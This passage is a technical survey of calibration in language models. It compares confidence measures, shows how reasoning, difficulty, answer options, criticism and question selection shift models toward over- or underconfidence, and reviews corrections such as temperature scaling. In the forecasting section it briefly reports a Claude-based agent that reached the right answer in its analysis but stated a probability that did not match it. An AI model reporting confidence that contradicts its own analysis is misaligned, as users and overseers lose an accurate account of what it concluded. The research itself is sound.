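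The sampling settings may also partly explain why answer frequency did poorly without reasoning. The researchers used each model's recommended settings, which for InternVL3-9B were a temperature of 0.8 and a cutoff that drops the least likely tokens. Both make replies agree more often. For short answers, answer frequency and answer probability should nearly match at a temperature of 1, but on MathVista without reasoning, InternVL3-9B's answer frequency had an ECE of 0.179, against 0.047 for its answer probability.

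### Testing the explanation

Welch and colleagues call the mechanism implicit answer conditioning, meaning that the chain commits the model to an answer before the model writes it. In one of several tests, they measured the probability of the eventual answer at each point in the chain on MathVista. This probability rose at nearly the same rate whether the final answer was right or wrong.

They then took existing reasoning chains from Qwen3-VL-8B on 3,900 OK-VQA questions, hid every mention of the final answer, and recomputed that answer's probability. They scored how well the probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is random. The score was 0.498 without reasoning and 0.141 with it. Hiding the answer raised the score to 0.475, while hiding the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. Most of the drop on these questions therefore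 came from the answer already being in the text.

On MathVista, hiding the answer helped much less. The score rose from 0.115 to 0.200, compared with 0.522 without reasoning. This is probably because the result can be worked out from the calculation even when the number is hidden.

Chain length doesn't explain the rise in probability, because confidence was lower when chains were longer. Zeng and colleagues found the same pattern in their tests of stated confidence.

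They also asked each model whether its answer was correct and recorded the probability of "yes", a measure much like P(True). With reasoning, the ECE of this measure fell for all four models on MMMU-Pro-Vision and MathVista but rose for all four on OK-VQA. A yes-or-no verdict is about the answer as a whole, so a chain that names the answer doesn't determine the verdict in the same way.

### Reasoning models that keep their probabilities spread

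Reasoning models differ in how certain they are of their final token. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič et al., 2026) compared the probabilities that base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models gave to the final letter on multiple-choice questions. Instruction tuning made many models, though not the Mistral ones, put nearly all their probability on one letter. Two families of reasoning models, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral, also put nearly all their probability on one letter. But Qwen3 and the distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 spread theirs over several options, and were calibrated about as well as base models or better.

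Müller and colleagues attribute this to the content of the chains. Chains from Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 compare several options at length, while those from gpt-oss and Magistral narrow to one early. The researchers suspect that differences in training are responsible, but the developers haven't published enough detail to check.

The result for Qwen3 conflicts with the near-total certainty of the Thinking version of Qwen3-VL, so model family alone doesn't predict how reasoning will affect the answer probability. The Qwen3 model has 30 billion parameters and processes text, while the Qwen3-VL model has 8 billion and processes images. Running both on the same text questions with the same prompt would show whether the images, the size or the prompt explains the difference.

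### Stated confidence against the other readings

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that, in models fine-tuned with human feedback, stated confidence was better calibrated than the models' conditional probabilities, which the paper estimated by sampling. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that stated confidence was still too high, and that agreement among sampled answers was a better measure.

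OpenAI's paper on the SimpleQA benchmark, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), measured both stated confidence and answer frequency. By both measures, o1-preview was better calibrated than o1-mini, and GPT-4o was better calibrated than GPT-4o mini. Stated confidence rose with accuracy, but the two still differed substantially. The researchers grouped repeated answers by matching their text exactly, so their answer frequencies are probably too low.

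Related work shows that models overstate their confidence on these questions. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) cites the OpenAI paper as finding that GPT-4o was overconfident, with an accuracy of 38.2%. *Chinese SimpleQA* (2024), which used the same method on questions in Chinese, found that every model was overconfident wherever it stated a confidence above 50%. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) used the SimpleQA prompt and found that models from several families still gave high confidence to wrong answers. When a model said it didn't know, its stated confidence was close to zero, so the number gave little extra information.

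*Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) found that models' stated confidence was much higher than their accuracy on logical problems, and that token probability only partly explained the confidence they stated.

### The prompt can reverse the direction

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, show why studies that compare stated confidence with token probability reach different conclusions. They asked five instruction-tuned models short questions from four datasets and had them give a guess and a probability in the same reply, without reasoning. They then kept each answer fixed and computed its token probability in different contexts, using the geometric mean over the answer's tokens so that length wouldn't matter.

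In one context, the answer came after the prompt that produced it, and in another it came after the question alone. The table gives averages over the 20 model-dataset pairs.

| Reading | Mean confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability after the bare question | 14.9% | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probability after the original prompt | 73.2% | 0.308 | 0.757 |
| Stated confidence | not given | 0.433 | 0.702 |

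The two token-probability readings have almost the same ECE but err in opposite directions. Mean confidence was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 pairs after the bare question, and above accuracy in all 20 after the original prompt. The gap between mean confidence and accuracy can't be larger than the ECE, so average accuracy must have been between 42% and 46%. The same answers were therefore about 28–31 points underconfident on average after the bare question and 27–31 points overconfident after the original prompt.

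A likely reason is that a chat model given a bare question often starts with a full sentence, so a one-word answer has a low probability as an opening even when the model would give that answer. Consistent with this, Kim and Kang found in a further test that an instruction to reply with only a short guess accounted for most of the change, while moving the label "Answer:" made little difference. The context also had much less effect on calibration when the models chose a letter from a list of options, for every model except Qwen3.5-9B.

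Stated confidence was above accuracy in all 15 pairs outside TruthfulQA, where the marking rule matters most. Whether stated confidence and token probability agree on the direction therefore depends on the context in which researchers read the token probability. When a model is judging an answer it is about to give, the original prompt seems the fairer context because the model would give its answer there. Both measures show overconfidence in that context, and token probability also ranked the answers better than stated confidence did.

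The experiment mostly covers models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The shift also appeared in four larger models with up to 72 billion, and was weaker in base models.

### Several readings of the same long answers

Müller and colleagues compared stated confidence, P(True) and answer frequency on much longer answers. They applied all three to the same 685,000 replies, which twelve instruction-tuned and reasoning models wrote to science and mathematics questions. The models mostly stated one of a few high confidence figures, and in the instruction-tuned models these figures had no relation to accuracy. Many models also gave P(True) values close to 1 whether or not the answer was right. Of the three measures, only answer frequency was well calibrated.

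Token probabilities and stated confidence can differ widely within the same model. The gpt-oss models assigned probabilities near 100% to a single answer letter, but their stated confidence tracked accuracy better than other models' did on hard science questions.

Müller and colleagues' good result for answer frequency may be compatible with Ding's finding that agreement exceeded accuracy by 21 to 41 points on GPQA Diamond, although both studies used GPQA questions. Müller and colleagues had the models judge each of the four options separately as correct or incorrect, with ten replies per option. Three of the four judgments on every question should be "incorrect", and rejecting a bad option is often easier than finding the right one. A model could therefore be well calibrated across all four judgments and still be overconfident in the option it would choose.

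Their main summary statistic is also a correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, which measures whether accuracy rises with confidence, not whether the two match. A model whose accuracy is always 20 points below its confidence would have a perfect correlation. The calibration plots support the claim that answer frequency was the best of the confidence measures tested, but they don't refute the overconfidence Ding measured on chosen answers.

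### The direction for each reading

| Reading | What it measures | What reasoning does to it | Direction found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-token probability | How likely the answer is to follow the text before it | Usually pushes it toward 100%, whether the answer is right or wrong; Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 were exceptions on text questions | Mostly overconfident after reasoning. Without reasoning, base models are close to calibrated on multiple-choice questions and most instruction-tuned models are overconfident, but the same answers can look underconfident after a bare question |
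| Answer frequency | How often separate attempts reach the same answer | Lowers its calibration error in vision-language models; makes base models underconfident on mathematics, where a vote is more accurate than a single reply | Base models are close to calibrated when they answer directly. Instruction-tuned models are mostly overconfident, except on easy mathematics with a chain of thought |
| Stated confidence | The number or phrase the model writes when asked | Usually makes it less inflated, as Yoon and colleagues found, though Mei and colleagues found that more effort can inflate it on obscure facts | Overconfident in nearly every test, most of all on hard questions |
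| P(True) and similar yes-or-no checks | The probability of a "correct" verdict on a given answer | Lowers its error on some question sets and raises it on others | Mostly overconfident in instruction-tuned models |

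## How do difficulty and the kind of task change the direction?

Models tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, because their stated confidence changes less than their accuracy does. The same model can be overconfident on one test and underconfident on another, even if researchers measure its confidence the same way on both. Listing the possible answers, asking for every valid answer or contradicting the model can also change the size of the error, and sometimes its direction.

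### Six question sets

Michael and colleagues ran a preregistered study, committing to their main analyses in advance. Across eleven models, stated confidence in the favored answer averaged 88% and accuracy averaged 79%, so the models were overconfident by 9 points overall.

The direction differed between question sets. SciQ contains science trivia, SAT-EN has questions about reading passages, BoolQ has true-or-false trivia, and LSAT-AR has logic puzzles from the American law school entrance exam. In HaluEval, the model rates an answer that the researchers supply. LifeEval asks about life expectancy. The table shows the average of the results that Michael and colleagues list for each model.

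| Question set | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Signed gap | Overconfident models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT-AR | 84.0% | 58.6% | +25 | 10 of 11 |
| HaluEval | 68.9% | 52.1% | +17 | 11 of 11 |
| BoolQ | 92.4% | 82.0% | +10 | 10 of 11 |
| LifeEval | 60.6% | 53.4% | +7 | 7 of 11 |
| SciQ | 91.0% | 96.2% | −5 | 1 of 11 |
| SAT-EN | 82.0% | 94.4% | −12 | 1 of 11 |

The overall result depends on how much weight each set gets. An unweighted average of the six rows gives about 80% confidence and 73% accuracy, both lower than the published figures. With more reading questions and fewer logic puzzles, the eleven models could have appeared underconfident overall.

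Accuracy on LSAT-AR averaged 58.6%, but no model scored near that. Four models (DeepSeek-R1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash) got more than 95% right and ranged from 15 points underconfident to 4 points overconfident. The other seven got between 29% and 45% right and were overconfident by 26 to 55 points. GPT-4o, for example, had a mean confidence of 85.6% and an accuracy of 36.0%. Every model answered the same puzzles, so how hard a question set is depends on the model answering it.

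The smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, was the only one overconfident on SciQ and SAT-EN. OpenAI's o3 was an exception in the other direction, underconfident by 15 points on both SciQ and LSAT-AR and by 22 on SAT-EN. Its largest overconfidence on any set was under 2 points.

HaluEval doesn't measure difficulty in the same way. About half of the supplied answers are true and the rest are hallucinations (false statements written to sound plausible), so "accuracy" is 52.1% for every model, however capable. A positive gap means that the model was too confident in the supplied answers on average. Claude Sonnet 4 was highly confident in almost all of them, with a mean confidence of 95.7%. The prompt presented the supplied answer as the model's own, which may explain some of the overconfidence, given what Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found.

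Difficulty doesn't explain everything in the table either, since models were about equally accurate on SciQ and SAT-EN but more than twice as underconfident on SAT-EN. The format may also have contributed to the underconfidence on both sets. For multiple-choice questions, each model had to divide 100% among all the options, and giving even 3% or 5% to each wrong option lowers the confidence in the favored one. For BoolQ, the models gave a single number instead. But they were most overconfident on LSAT-AR, which used the same format as SciQ, so the format can't be the main cause.

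### LifeEval

Comparing trivia with logic puzzles changes the subject as well as the difficulty. Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval to change only the difficulty. The model guesses a person's age at death from their sex and current age, and the guess must come within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. In one example from the paper, the model guesses that an American man who has lived to at least 25 will die at 78, and gives a 35% chance that this is within 5 years of the truth.

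The researchers didn't need to know when any real person died. They calculated the true chance of success from the life tables of the US Social Security Administration:

$$p = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i(a,s)\, q_i(s).$$

Here k is the guess and r is the allowed distance, which the paper calls the radius. Sᵢ(a, s) is the chance that a person of sex s who has reached age a will live to age i, and qᵢ(s) is the chance that someone who reaches age i will die at that age. The sum is the question's score and replaces the usual mark of right or wrong.

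The tables also give the best possible guess for each question, and therefore the highest score any model could get. Difficulty is one minus that score. The highest possible average is 56.8%, and ten of the eleven models scored between 53.0% and 54.6%. Since those ten scores are so similar, the ten models differ in overconfidence almost entirely because they differ in confidence.

With a radius of 1 year, the models' mean confidence was 34.2% and the true chance of success was 9.6%, so they were overconfident by about 25 points. With a radius of 20 years, their mean confidence was 80.5% and the true chance was 92.0%, so they were underconfident by 11.5 points. From the narrowest range to the widest, the true chance rose by 82 points but mean confidence rose by only 46.

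LifeEval uses public tables, and some models may have learned them in training. Michael and colleagues searched the models' written reasoning for signs of this, using Claude Sonnet 4 to judge each response. Claude found strong evidence of specific table values in 22.3% of responses, including 71.5% of DeepSeek-R1's and none of GPT-4o's. The hard-easy effect remained among the responses with no such evidence. A model that remembers the tables should be able to state the right probability, so the test would still be a fair measure of calibration, but some models may have recalled the difficulty rather than judged it.

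### Why the direction reverses

The hard-easy effect appears whenever confidence changes too little with difficulty. In the simplest case, a model gives 80% confidence to every answer. The table compares this model with one whose confidence changes by half a percentage point for every percentage point change in accuracy.

| Accuracy | Signed gap with confidence always 80% | Confidence with a half-strength response | Signed gap |
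|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +30 | 65% | +15 |
| 65% | +15 | 72.5% | +7.5 |
| 80% | 0 | 80% | 0 |
| 95% | −15 | 87.5% | −7.5 |

The model with constant confidence goes from 30 points of overconfidence to 15 points of underconfidence as its accuracy rises. A model whose confidence responds more strongly to difficulty has smaller calibration errors, but it switches from overconfidence to underconfidence at the same point.

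If confidence is α + β × accuracy, with β below 1, overconfidence changes to underconfidence as accuracy rises past α/(1 − β). A straight line through the LifeEval results for the narrowest and widest ranges has a β of 0.56 and puts this change at an accuracy of about 66%. That threshold doesn't hold for language models in general, since they were still overconfident on BoolQ, where they got 82% right.

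Psychologists have known about the same pattern in people, called the hard-easy effect, since the 1970s. Michael and colleagues favor a statistical explanation, in which confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy and so changes less than accuracy does. On this account, the effect doesn't require a motive such as vanity, so it isn't surprising in a machine.

The effect can appear in a model that is calibrated on the whole set of questions. Suppose a model gives every answer 80% confidence, and it answers 65% of the harder half of the questions correctly and 95% of the easier half. It is right 80% of the time overall, so it is perfectly calibrated. If researchers measure the halves separately, though, it looks overconfident by 15 points on the harder half and underconfident by 15 points on the easier half. When nothing in the questions distinguishes the halves, the model can't adjust its confidence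 to match each one.

LifeEval prompts state the radius, which is how many years off a guess can be and still count as correct, so missing information about difficulty can't explain the miscalibration there. Guessing someone's age at death to within a year is harder than guessing it to within 20, yet a model's confidence doesn't change enough between the two.

### Reasoning and chat models on LifeEval

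On LifeEval, the five reasoning models' confidence averaged 53.5% and their scores averaged 54.2%. The six chat models' confidence averaged 66.5% and their scores averaged 52.8%, so they were overconfident by almost 14 points.

Michael and colleagues also calculated a coefficient for how fast each model's overconfidence grows with difficulty. It is about 1 for a model whose confidence never changes and 0 for a model whose confidence exactly follows its true chance of being correct. The average was 0.168 for reasoning models and 0.732 for chat models. The table pairs models from the same developer.

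| Developer | Reasoning model | Signed gap, coefficient | Chat model | Signed gap, coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | +2.8, 0.053 | DeepSeek-V3 | +10.5, 0.782 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.4, 0.092 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | +9.8, 0.192 |
| OpenAI | o3 | −0.1, 0.189 | GPT-4o | +5.2, 0.604 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4 | −4.2, 0.327 | Claude Haiku 3 | +26.7, 0.996 |

The coefficient of 0.996 for Claude Haiku 3 means that its confidence hardly changed with difficulty. Its confidence averaged about 80%, much like the imaginary model with constant confidence.

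The chat and reasoning groups are not matched pairs, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of reasoning. Haiku 3 is older and smaller than Sonnet 4, and the chat group includes two Llama models with no reasoning counterpart. The labels are also questionable. Gemini 2.5 Flash is labeled a chat model, but its low coefficient and 96.5% accuracy on LSAT-AR resemble those of the reasoning models. The two Claude Sonnet models are labeled reasoning models but got fewer than half of the LSAT-AR puzzles right.

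Memorized tables could explain some of the difference, since strong evidence of them was most common in DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. But Claude Sonnet 3.7, which showed such evidence in only one response, had a coefficient of 0.180, while GPT-4o, which showed none, had one of 0.604. This gap agrees with the matched comparisons by Yoon and colleagues.

### Adding answer options

Listing the possible answers can make a question easier without changing its subject. Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, gave six models the 4,326 factual questions in SimpleQA, first as open questions and then with four options. GPT-4o mini wrote the three wrong options for each question. The table gives results without options and then with them. Its last column is the sum of accuracy and ECE, an upper limit on mean confidence.

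| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Confidence limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1%, 73.4% | 0.450, 0.037 | 80%, 77% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 20.4%, 65.4% | 0.612, 0.165 | 82%, 82% |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.5%, 47.4% | 0.750, 0.320 | 83%, 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.6%, 44.6% | 0.799, 0.367 | 85%, 81% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.8%, 44.0% | 0.810, 0.361 | 86%, 80% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.5%, 45.6% | 0.799, 0.367 | 85%, 82% |

Chhikara suggests that the options improve calibration by constraining the model, but the last column points to a simpler explanation. Accuracy rose by 38 to 45 points in every model, while the limit on confidence fell by at most 6 points. If nearly all of the error was overconfidence, the models stated roughly 80% confidence with or without options. In that case, GPT-4o became well calibrated because its accuracy rose almost to its existing confidence. The small models remained overconfident by more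 than 30 points because their accuracy rose only to about 45%.

(The limits for the open questions are approximate. Models declined to answer between 6% and 33% of them, and these count against accuracy in the table.)

If this explanation is right, GPT-4o should be underconfident on even easier multiple-choice questions. In the study by Michael and colleagues, it was underconfident by 5 points on SciQ and 14 on SAT-EN, although the prompts were different.

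A small model generated the wrong options, and some may have been easy to reject. More convincing options would presumably have made GPT-4o less accurate and therefore more overconfident.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Many claims about overconfidence in recent models rest on a single very hard test. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the company Scale AI. Models give an answer and a confidence. The leaderboard reports the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, which squares the difference between confidence and accuracy in each bin before averaging:

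$$\sqrt{\sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\bigl(\text{conf}(m) - \text{acc}(m)\bigr)^2}.$$

Squaring gives large errors more weight than ECE does and removes the sign of each error. The table shows models from 2026, with Scale AI figures listed in Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam* article in May of that year. The last column shows the approximate error if the model were 100% confident in every answer.

| Model | Accuracy | RMS calibration error | Error at constant 100% confidence |
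|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 54 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 56 |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 64 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 | 76 |

In Scale Labs' autumn 2026 ranking for *Humanity's Last Exam*, the most accurate model gets 54.8% right with a calibration error of 39, and the runner-up gets 46.5% right with an error of 20. The runner-up is as accurate as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview but has less than half its error, so higher accuracy doesn't fully explain the improvement in calibration since the exam's release.

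When the exam came out, models had accuracy below 10% and calibration errors above 80. They could only have been overconfident, because a model that is rarely right has little room for underconfidence. At 46.5% accuracy, a calibration error of 20 could in principle reflect overconfidence or underconfidence, and readers can't tell which unless the leaderboard shows mean confidence. Scale AI did publish that figure for four earlier OpenAI models.

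| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (high effort) | 20.3% | 55% | +35 |
| o4-mini (high effort) | 18.1% | 77% | +59 |
| o3-mini (high effort, text only) | 13.4% | 96% | +83 |
| o1 | 8.0% | 93% | +85 |

(The RMS errors published with these figures are 2 or 3 points smaller than the gap for the last three models. That is impossible if both come from the same answers, so the exact sizes are uncertain.)

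These results show o3 as badly overconfident, but it was underconfident by 22 points on SAT-EN, so neither test alone shows its general tendency. The two tests used different prompts, and SAT-EN used a high effort setting, but confidence that changed too little with difficulty could explain both results.

The way organizers chose the questions also makes a finding of overconfidence more likely. Scale Labs explains that human reviewers considered a question with an exact answer only if several leading models had answered it incorrectly, and that about 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions passed this stage. Even a perfectly calibrated model looks overconfident on questions chosen because it got them wrong. This selection most directly affects the models used as filters. Newer models probably share some of their weaknesses, so they may also be affected, but less.

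Mistakes in the answer key also make models look more overconfident, because marking a right answer wrong lowers accuracy without lowering confidence. Wikipedia reports an estimate by the research group FutureHouse that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. Those subjects make up about 18% of the exam, so the suspect answers would be about 5% of the total, too few to explain a gap of 35 points or more.

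Overconfidence on these questions still matters, because people may well ask a model questions that it can't answer, and confident wrong answers do the most damage there. But the results only support a claim about hard questions, and researchers often treat them as evidence of a general trait. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, for instance, describes a risk index that averages six tests and uses miscalibration on this exam as its test of overconfidence. A developer could improve a model's score on that test by lowering its confidence on every question, which would make a model like o3 even more underconfident on easy ones.

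### Tasks with many valid answers

Most calibration tests have one right answer per question. Guan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence*, instead asked models to find every valid answer. One task was to build all the course timetables that avoid conflicts between classes, teachers and rooms. The other was to list every subset of given integers that adds up to a target. The researchers computed all the solutions to each problem and used the number of solutions to measure difficulty.

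They compared each model's stated confidence with its recall, the share of all valid solutions it found. If a problem has 20 valid solutions and a model finds 4 of them, its recall is 20%. If the model states 90% confidence in that list, it is overconfident by 70 percentage points on this measure, even though all 4 solutions are valid.

On timetabling, models that wrote a short chain of thought had an ECE above 78 points in all three families tested (Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT). Their confidence stayed high as the number of solutions grew and recall fell, which is the hard-easy pattern again. Reasoning models from the same families lowered their confidence on the harder problems. Their ECE was at least 18 points lower, but it was still above 56 points for the open models, compared with below 10 for OpenAI's o4-mini.

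Some of this overconfidence may arise because the model misunderstands the question and rates whether its listed answers are valid, not whether the list is complete. On the subset task, Qwen3-8B in thinking mode had a recall of 21.2% and an ECE of 68.3 points, so its mean confidence was at most about 90%. Of the subsets it listed, 86.0% were valid. If its confidence was near that limit, it was close to the share of listed answers that were valid but far above the share of all valid answers that it found. On timetabling, only 54.9% of its listed answers were valid and its confidence was at most 87%, so misunderstanding the question is less likely to explain the whole error.

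A model can also look underconfident on questions with several valid answers, such as the earlier example of naming a city in France, if confidence is measured by how often the model gives the same answer. So whether it looks overconfident or underconfident depends on whether researchers score a single acceptable answer by its frequency or a full list by its completeness.

### Forecasts that hedge towards 50%

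Writers on AI have reported underconfidence in forecasting, where a model can hedge by keeping its probabilities close to 50%. If a model gives a 70% chance to each of a hundred events, of which 90 happen, and a 30% chance to each of another hundred, of which 10 happen, it is underconfident because the outcomes were more predictable than its forecasts implied.

Researchers would miss this if they computed the usual signed gap from the probability of "yes". The mean forecast is 50% and half of the events happen, so the gap is zero. Researchers have to use the probability of the outcome the model favors, which is 70% in both groups. That outcome occurs 90% of the time, so the signed gap is −20 points. On a calibration plot of the "yes" forecasts, hedging appears as a curve steeper than the diagonal.

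The evidence that models do this is thin. Schwarz (2026), writing for the forecasting company FutureSearch, describes four cases involving an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Expert auditors found that the agent had reached the right answer in its analysis but then assigned a probability that didn't fit it.

The four selected cases show that an agent can hedge against its own analysis, but not how often this happens or whether forecasting agents are underconfident on average. Testing for average underconfidence would require comparing the agent's confidence in its favored outcome with how often that outcome occurred, across a large set of resolved questions.

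There is also evidence of overconfidence in forecasting. In the study described earlier, agreement among a model's replies was well above accuracy at low temperatures. But agreement measures only how often a model repeats an answer, and a model could give the same forecast in every reply while stating a cautious probability.

### Confidence after a contradiction

A model can lose too much confidence when someone disagrees with it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, tested this mainly on Gemma 3 12B, an instruction-tuned model from Google. The model chose between two possible latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. It then received advice, supposedly from another language model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, and gave a final answer. The researchers invented the adviser and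 controlled whether it agreed, disagreed or gave no answer, and whether the model could see its first choice.

They measured confidence by answer-token probability. Gemma's probabilities were too concentrated to begin with, so the researchers flattened them with a temperature of 3.3.

The researchers compared the model's final confidence with that of an ideal observer who follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Suppose the model is 75% confident in its first answer, and an adviser with 70% accuracy picks the other option. The ideal confidence in the first answer is then

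$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.75}{0.3 \times 0.75 + 0.7 \times 0.25} = 56\%.$$

If the adviser agrees, the ideal confidence is 88%. In this example, even an ideal observer reacts more to disagreement than to agreement, with a drop of 19 points against a rise of about 13. The size of a change in a model's confidence therefore isn't enough to show that the model overreacts, and has to be compared with the change Bayes' rule gives.

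Kumaran and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to opposing advice, and much more than they gave to supporting advice. When advice contradicts a model's first answer, this lowers the model's confidence in that answer below the ideal level, which the researchers call underconfidence.

Gemma was less likely to change its answer when it could see its first choice. It switched in 13.1% of cases when that choice was visible, compared with 32.5% when it was hidden. It never switched if the choice was visible and the adviser agreed or gave no answer. The researchers report that GPT-4o and o1-preview also tend to keep a visible answer and are also sensitive to criticism. Whether a model ends up overconfident or underconfident after a challenge therefore depends on the balance between these two tendencies.

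This underconfidence differs from the signed gap used for the other tasks. The researchers assigned the advice without regard to the truth, so disagreement was unrelated to whether the first answer was right. They designed the questions so that models would get about 75% of them right, and contradicting every first answer doesn't change that accuracy. An ideal observer that believed the adviser and lowered its confidence to 56% would be underconfident by 19 points against actual accuracy, even though it had responded perfectly to what it was told. A user who objects without good reason puts a model in much the same position.

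## Can overconfidence be corrected without causing underconfidence?

Overconfidence can be corrected without causing underconfidence, at least on questions like those used to tune the correction. In a 2026 study, models trained on mathematics ended up with confidence within about one percentage point of their accuracy on new mathematics problems. On less familiar questions, corrected models mostly stay overconfident, though less than before. Many corrections, such as label smoothing and presenting a model's answer as the user's, simply lower confidence. They can therefore cause underconfidence, because lowering confidence helps only while it is too high.

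### Temperature scaling

The simplest correction leaves the model itself unchanged. To give probabilities to its options, a model first computes a raw score zᵢ for each one. Temperature scaling divides every score by the same number T before turning the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

This is the sampling-temperature formula written in terms of scores and applied to the reported confidence. A T above 1 lowers confidence and a T below 1 raises it, without changing the model's answers.

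Suppose a model gives 95% probability to one of two options, or odds of 19 to 1. A temperature (T) of 2 takes the square root of the odds, giving about 4.4 to 1, or 81%. A T of 3 takes the cube root, giving about 2.7 to 1, or 73%. If the model is right 80% of the time, a T of 2 leaves it overconfident by 1 point, and a T of 3 makes it underconfident by 7. A T of 2.12 would lower its confidence to 80%, matching its accuracy.

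Developers usually choose the temperature T that minimizes log loss on a set of questions with known answers, though *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) notes that some minimize ECE instead. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared several corrections and found that temperature scaling, the simplest and fastest, was often the most effective.

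Fitting T can correct underconfidence as well as overconfidence. If the model is underconfident on the labeled questions, the best T is below 1. But a T fitted on one set of questions can cause underconfidence when developers use it on others. If the model above also assigns 95% confidence to its answers on an easier test, and gets 95% of them right, it needs no correction there. A T of 2.12 would lower its confidence to 80% and make it underconfident by 15 points.

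### One temperature for hard and easy questions

The hard-easy effect causes this problem within a single test. Suppose half the questions in a two-option test are hard and half are easy. The model is 80% confident on the hard questions but gets 60% right, and 90% confident on the easy ones but gets 97% right.

| T | Confidence on hard questions | Signed gap | Confidence on easy questions | Signed gap |
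|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.63 | 90% | +30 | 97% | 0 |
| 1 (no correction) | 80% | +20 | 90% | −7 |
| 1.18 | 76% | +16 | 87% | −10 |
| 3.42 | 60% | 0 | 66% | −31 |

Correcting overconfidence on the hard questions requires a temperature (T) above 1, but correcting underconfidence on the easy ones requires a T below 1, so any single value that improves calibration on one group worsens it on the other. Log loss is lowest at a T of about 1.18, which reduces ECE only from 13.5 to 13.4 points because the model becomes slightly less overconfident on the hard questions but more underconfident on the easy ones.

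Using separate temperatures (T) for hard and easy questions would correct both overconfidence and underconfidence if developers could tell which group a question belongs to. If the model gave the same confidence to hard and easy questions, no adjustment based on confidence alone could separate them.

### Using the base model's confidence

Temperature scaling needs labeled questions, which are expensive in fields such as medicine. In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) avoid the need for labels by choosing the T that brings the post-trained model's probabilities closest to the base model's. They use the base model as the reference because base models are close to calibrated on multiple-choice questions when they answer directly.

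When they did this with all the questions, it overcorrected. Their calibration plots show Yi-1.5-9B-Chat becoming clearly underconfident on two MMLU subjects, computer security and college chemistry, and they found the same problem in other models. They attribute the underconfidence to questions on which the two models choose different answers. An invented two-option test shows how such questions cause it.

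The post-trained model always assigns 95% confidence to its answer, and the base model always assigns 75% to its own. They agree on 80% of the questions. On the rest, the base model is right 40% of the time and the post-trained model 60%. Overall, the post-trained model gets 79% right and the base model gets 75% right, so the base model is calibrated.

| Questions used to choose T | T | Post-trained model's confidence | Signed gap |
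|---|---|---|---|
| None (no correction) | 1 | 95% | +16 |
| All | 4.8 | 65% | −14 |
| Only those on which the models agree | 2.7 | 75% | −4 |

Where the models disagree, the base model gives only 25% to the post-trained model's answer. No T can bring the post-trained model's confidence in its favorite of two options below 50%, so the closest match to 25% on those questions is 50%, which requires an infinite T. Including those questions when fitting T therefore raises T for every question.

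Luo and colleagues propose Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment, which leaves these questions out when choosing T. In the example, this removes 10 of the 14 points of underconfidence. The other 4 remain because the post-trained model now has the base model's confidence but is more accurate. If post-training had made the model less accurate, it would be overconfident instead.

This agrees with the first of Luo and colleagues' two propositions, which traces the leftover error to the difference in accuracy on the disputed questions. (The printed formula takes the difference over all questions and multiplies it by the share of disagreements, which seems to count that share twice.)

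Their second proposition is too strong. It states that the best T for a question is infinite whenever the base model gives the post-trained model's answer less than an even share of the probability. That is true with two options but not always with four. Suppose the post-trained model gives A 50%, B 45% and the other two options 2.5% each, while the base model gives B 70%, A 20% and the others 5% each. The base model gives A less than 25%, but the best T is only about 1.4, because both models give A and B more probability than the other options. The published proof relies on the mismatch shrinking continually as T rises, which doesn't happen in this case. Disagreement between the models can still make T too high, as the plots show, but not on every question.

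The table gives Luo and colleagues' average ECE over the 57 subjects of MMLU, with a separate T for each subject.

| Model | No correction | Base model as reference | Temperature scaling with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.164 | 0.084 | 0.087 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.237 | 0.086 | 0.097 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 0.162 | 0.095 | 0.086 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.129 | 0.078 | 0.084 |

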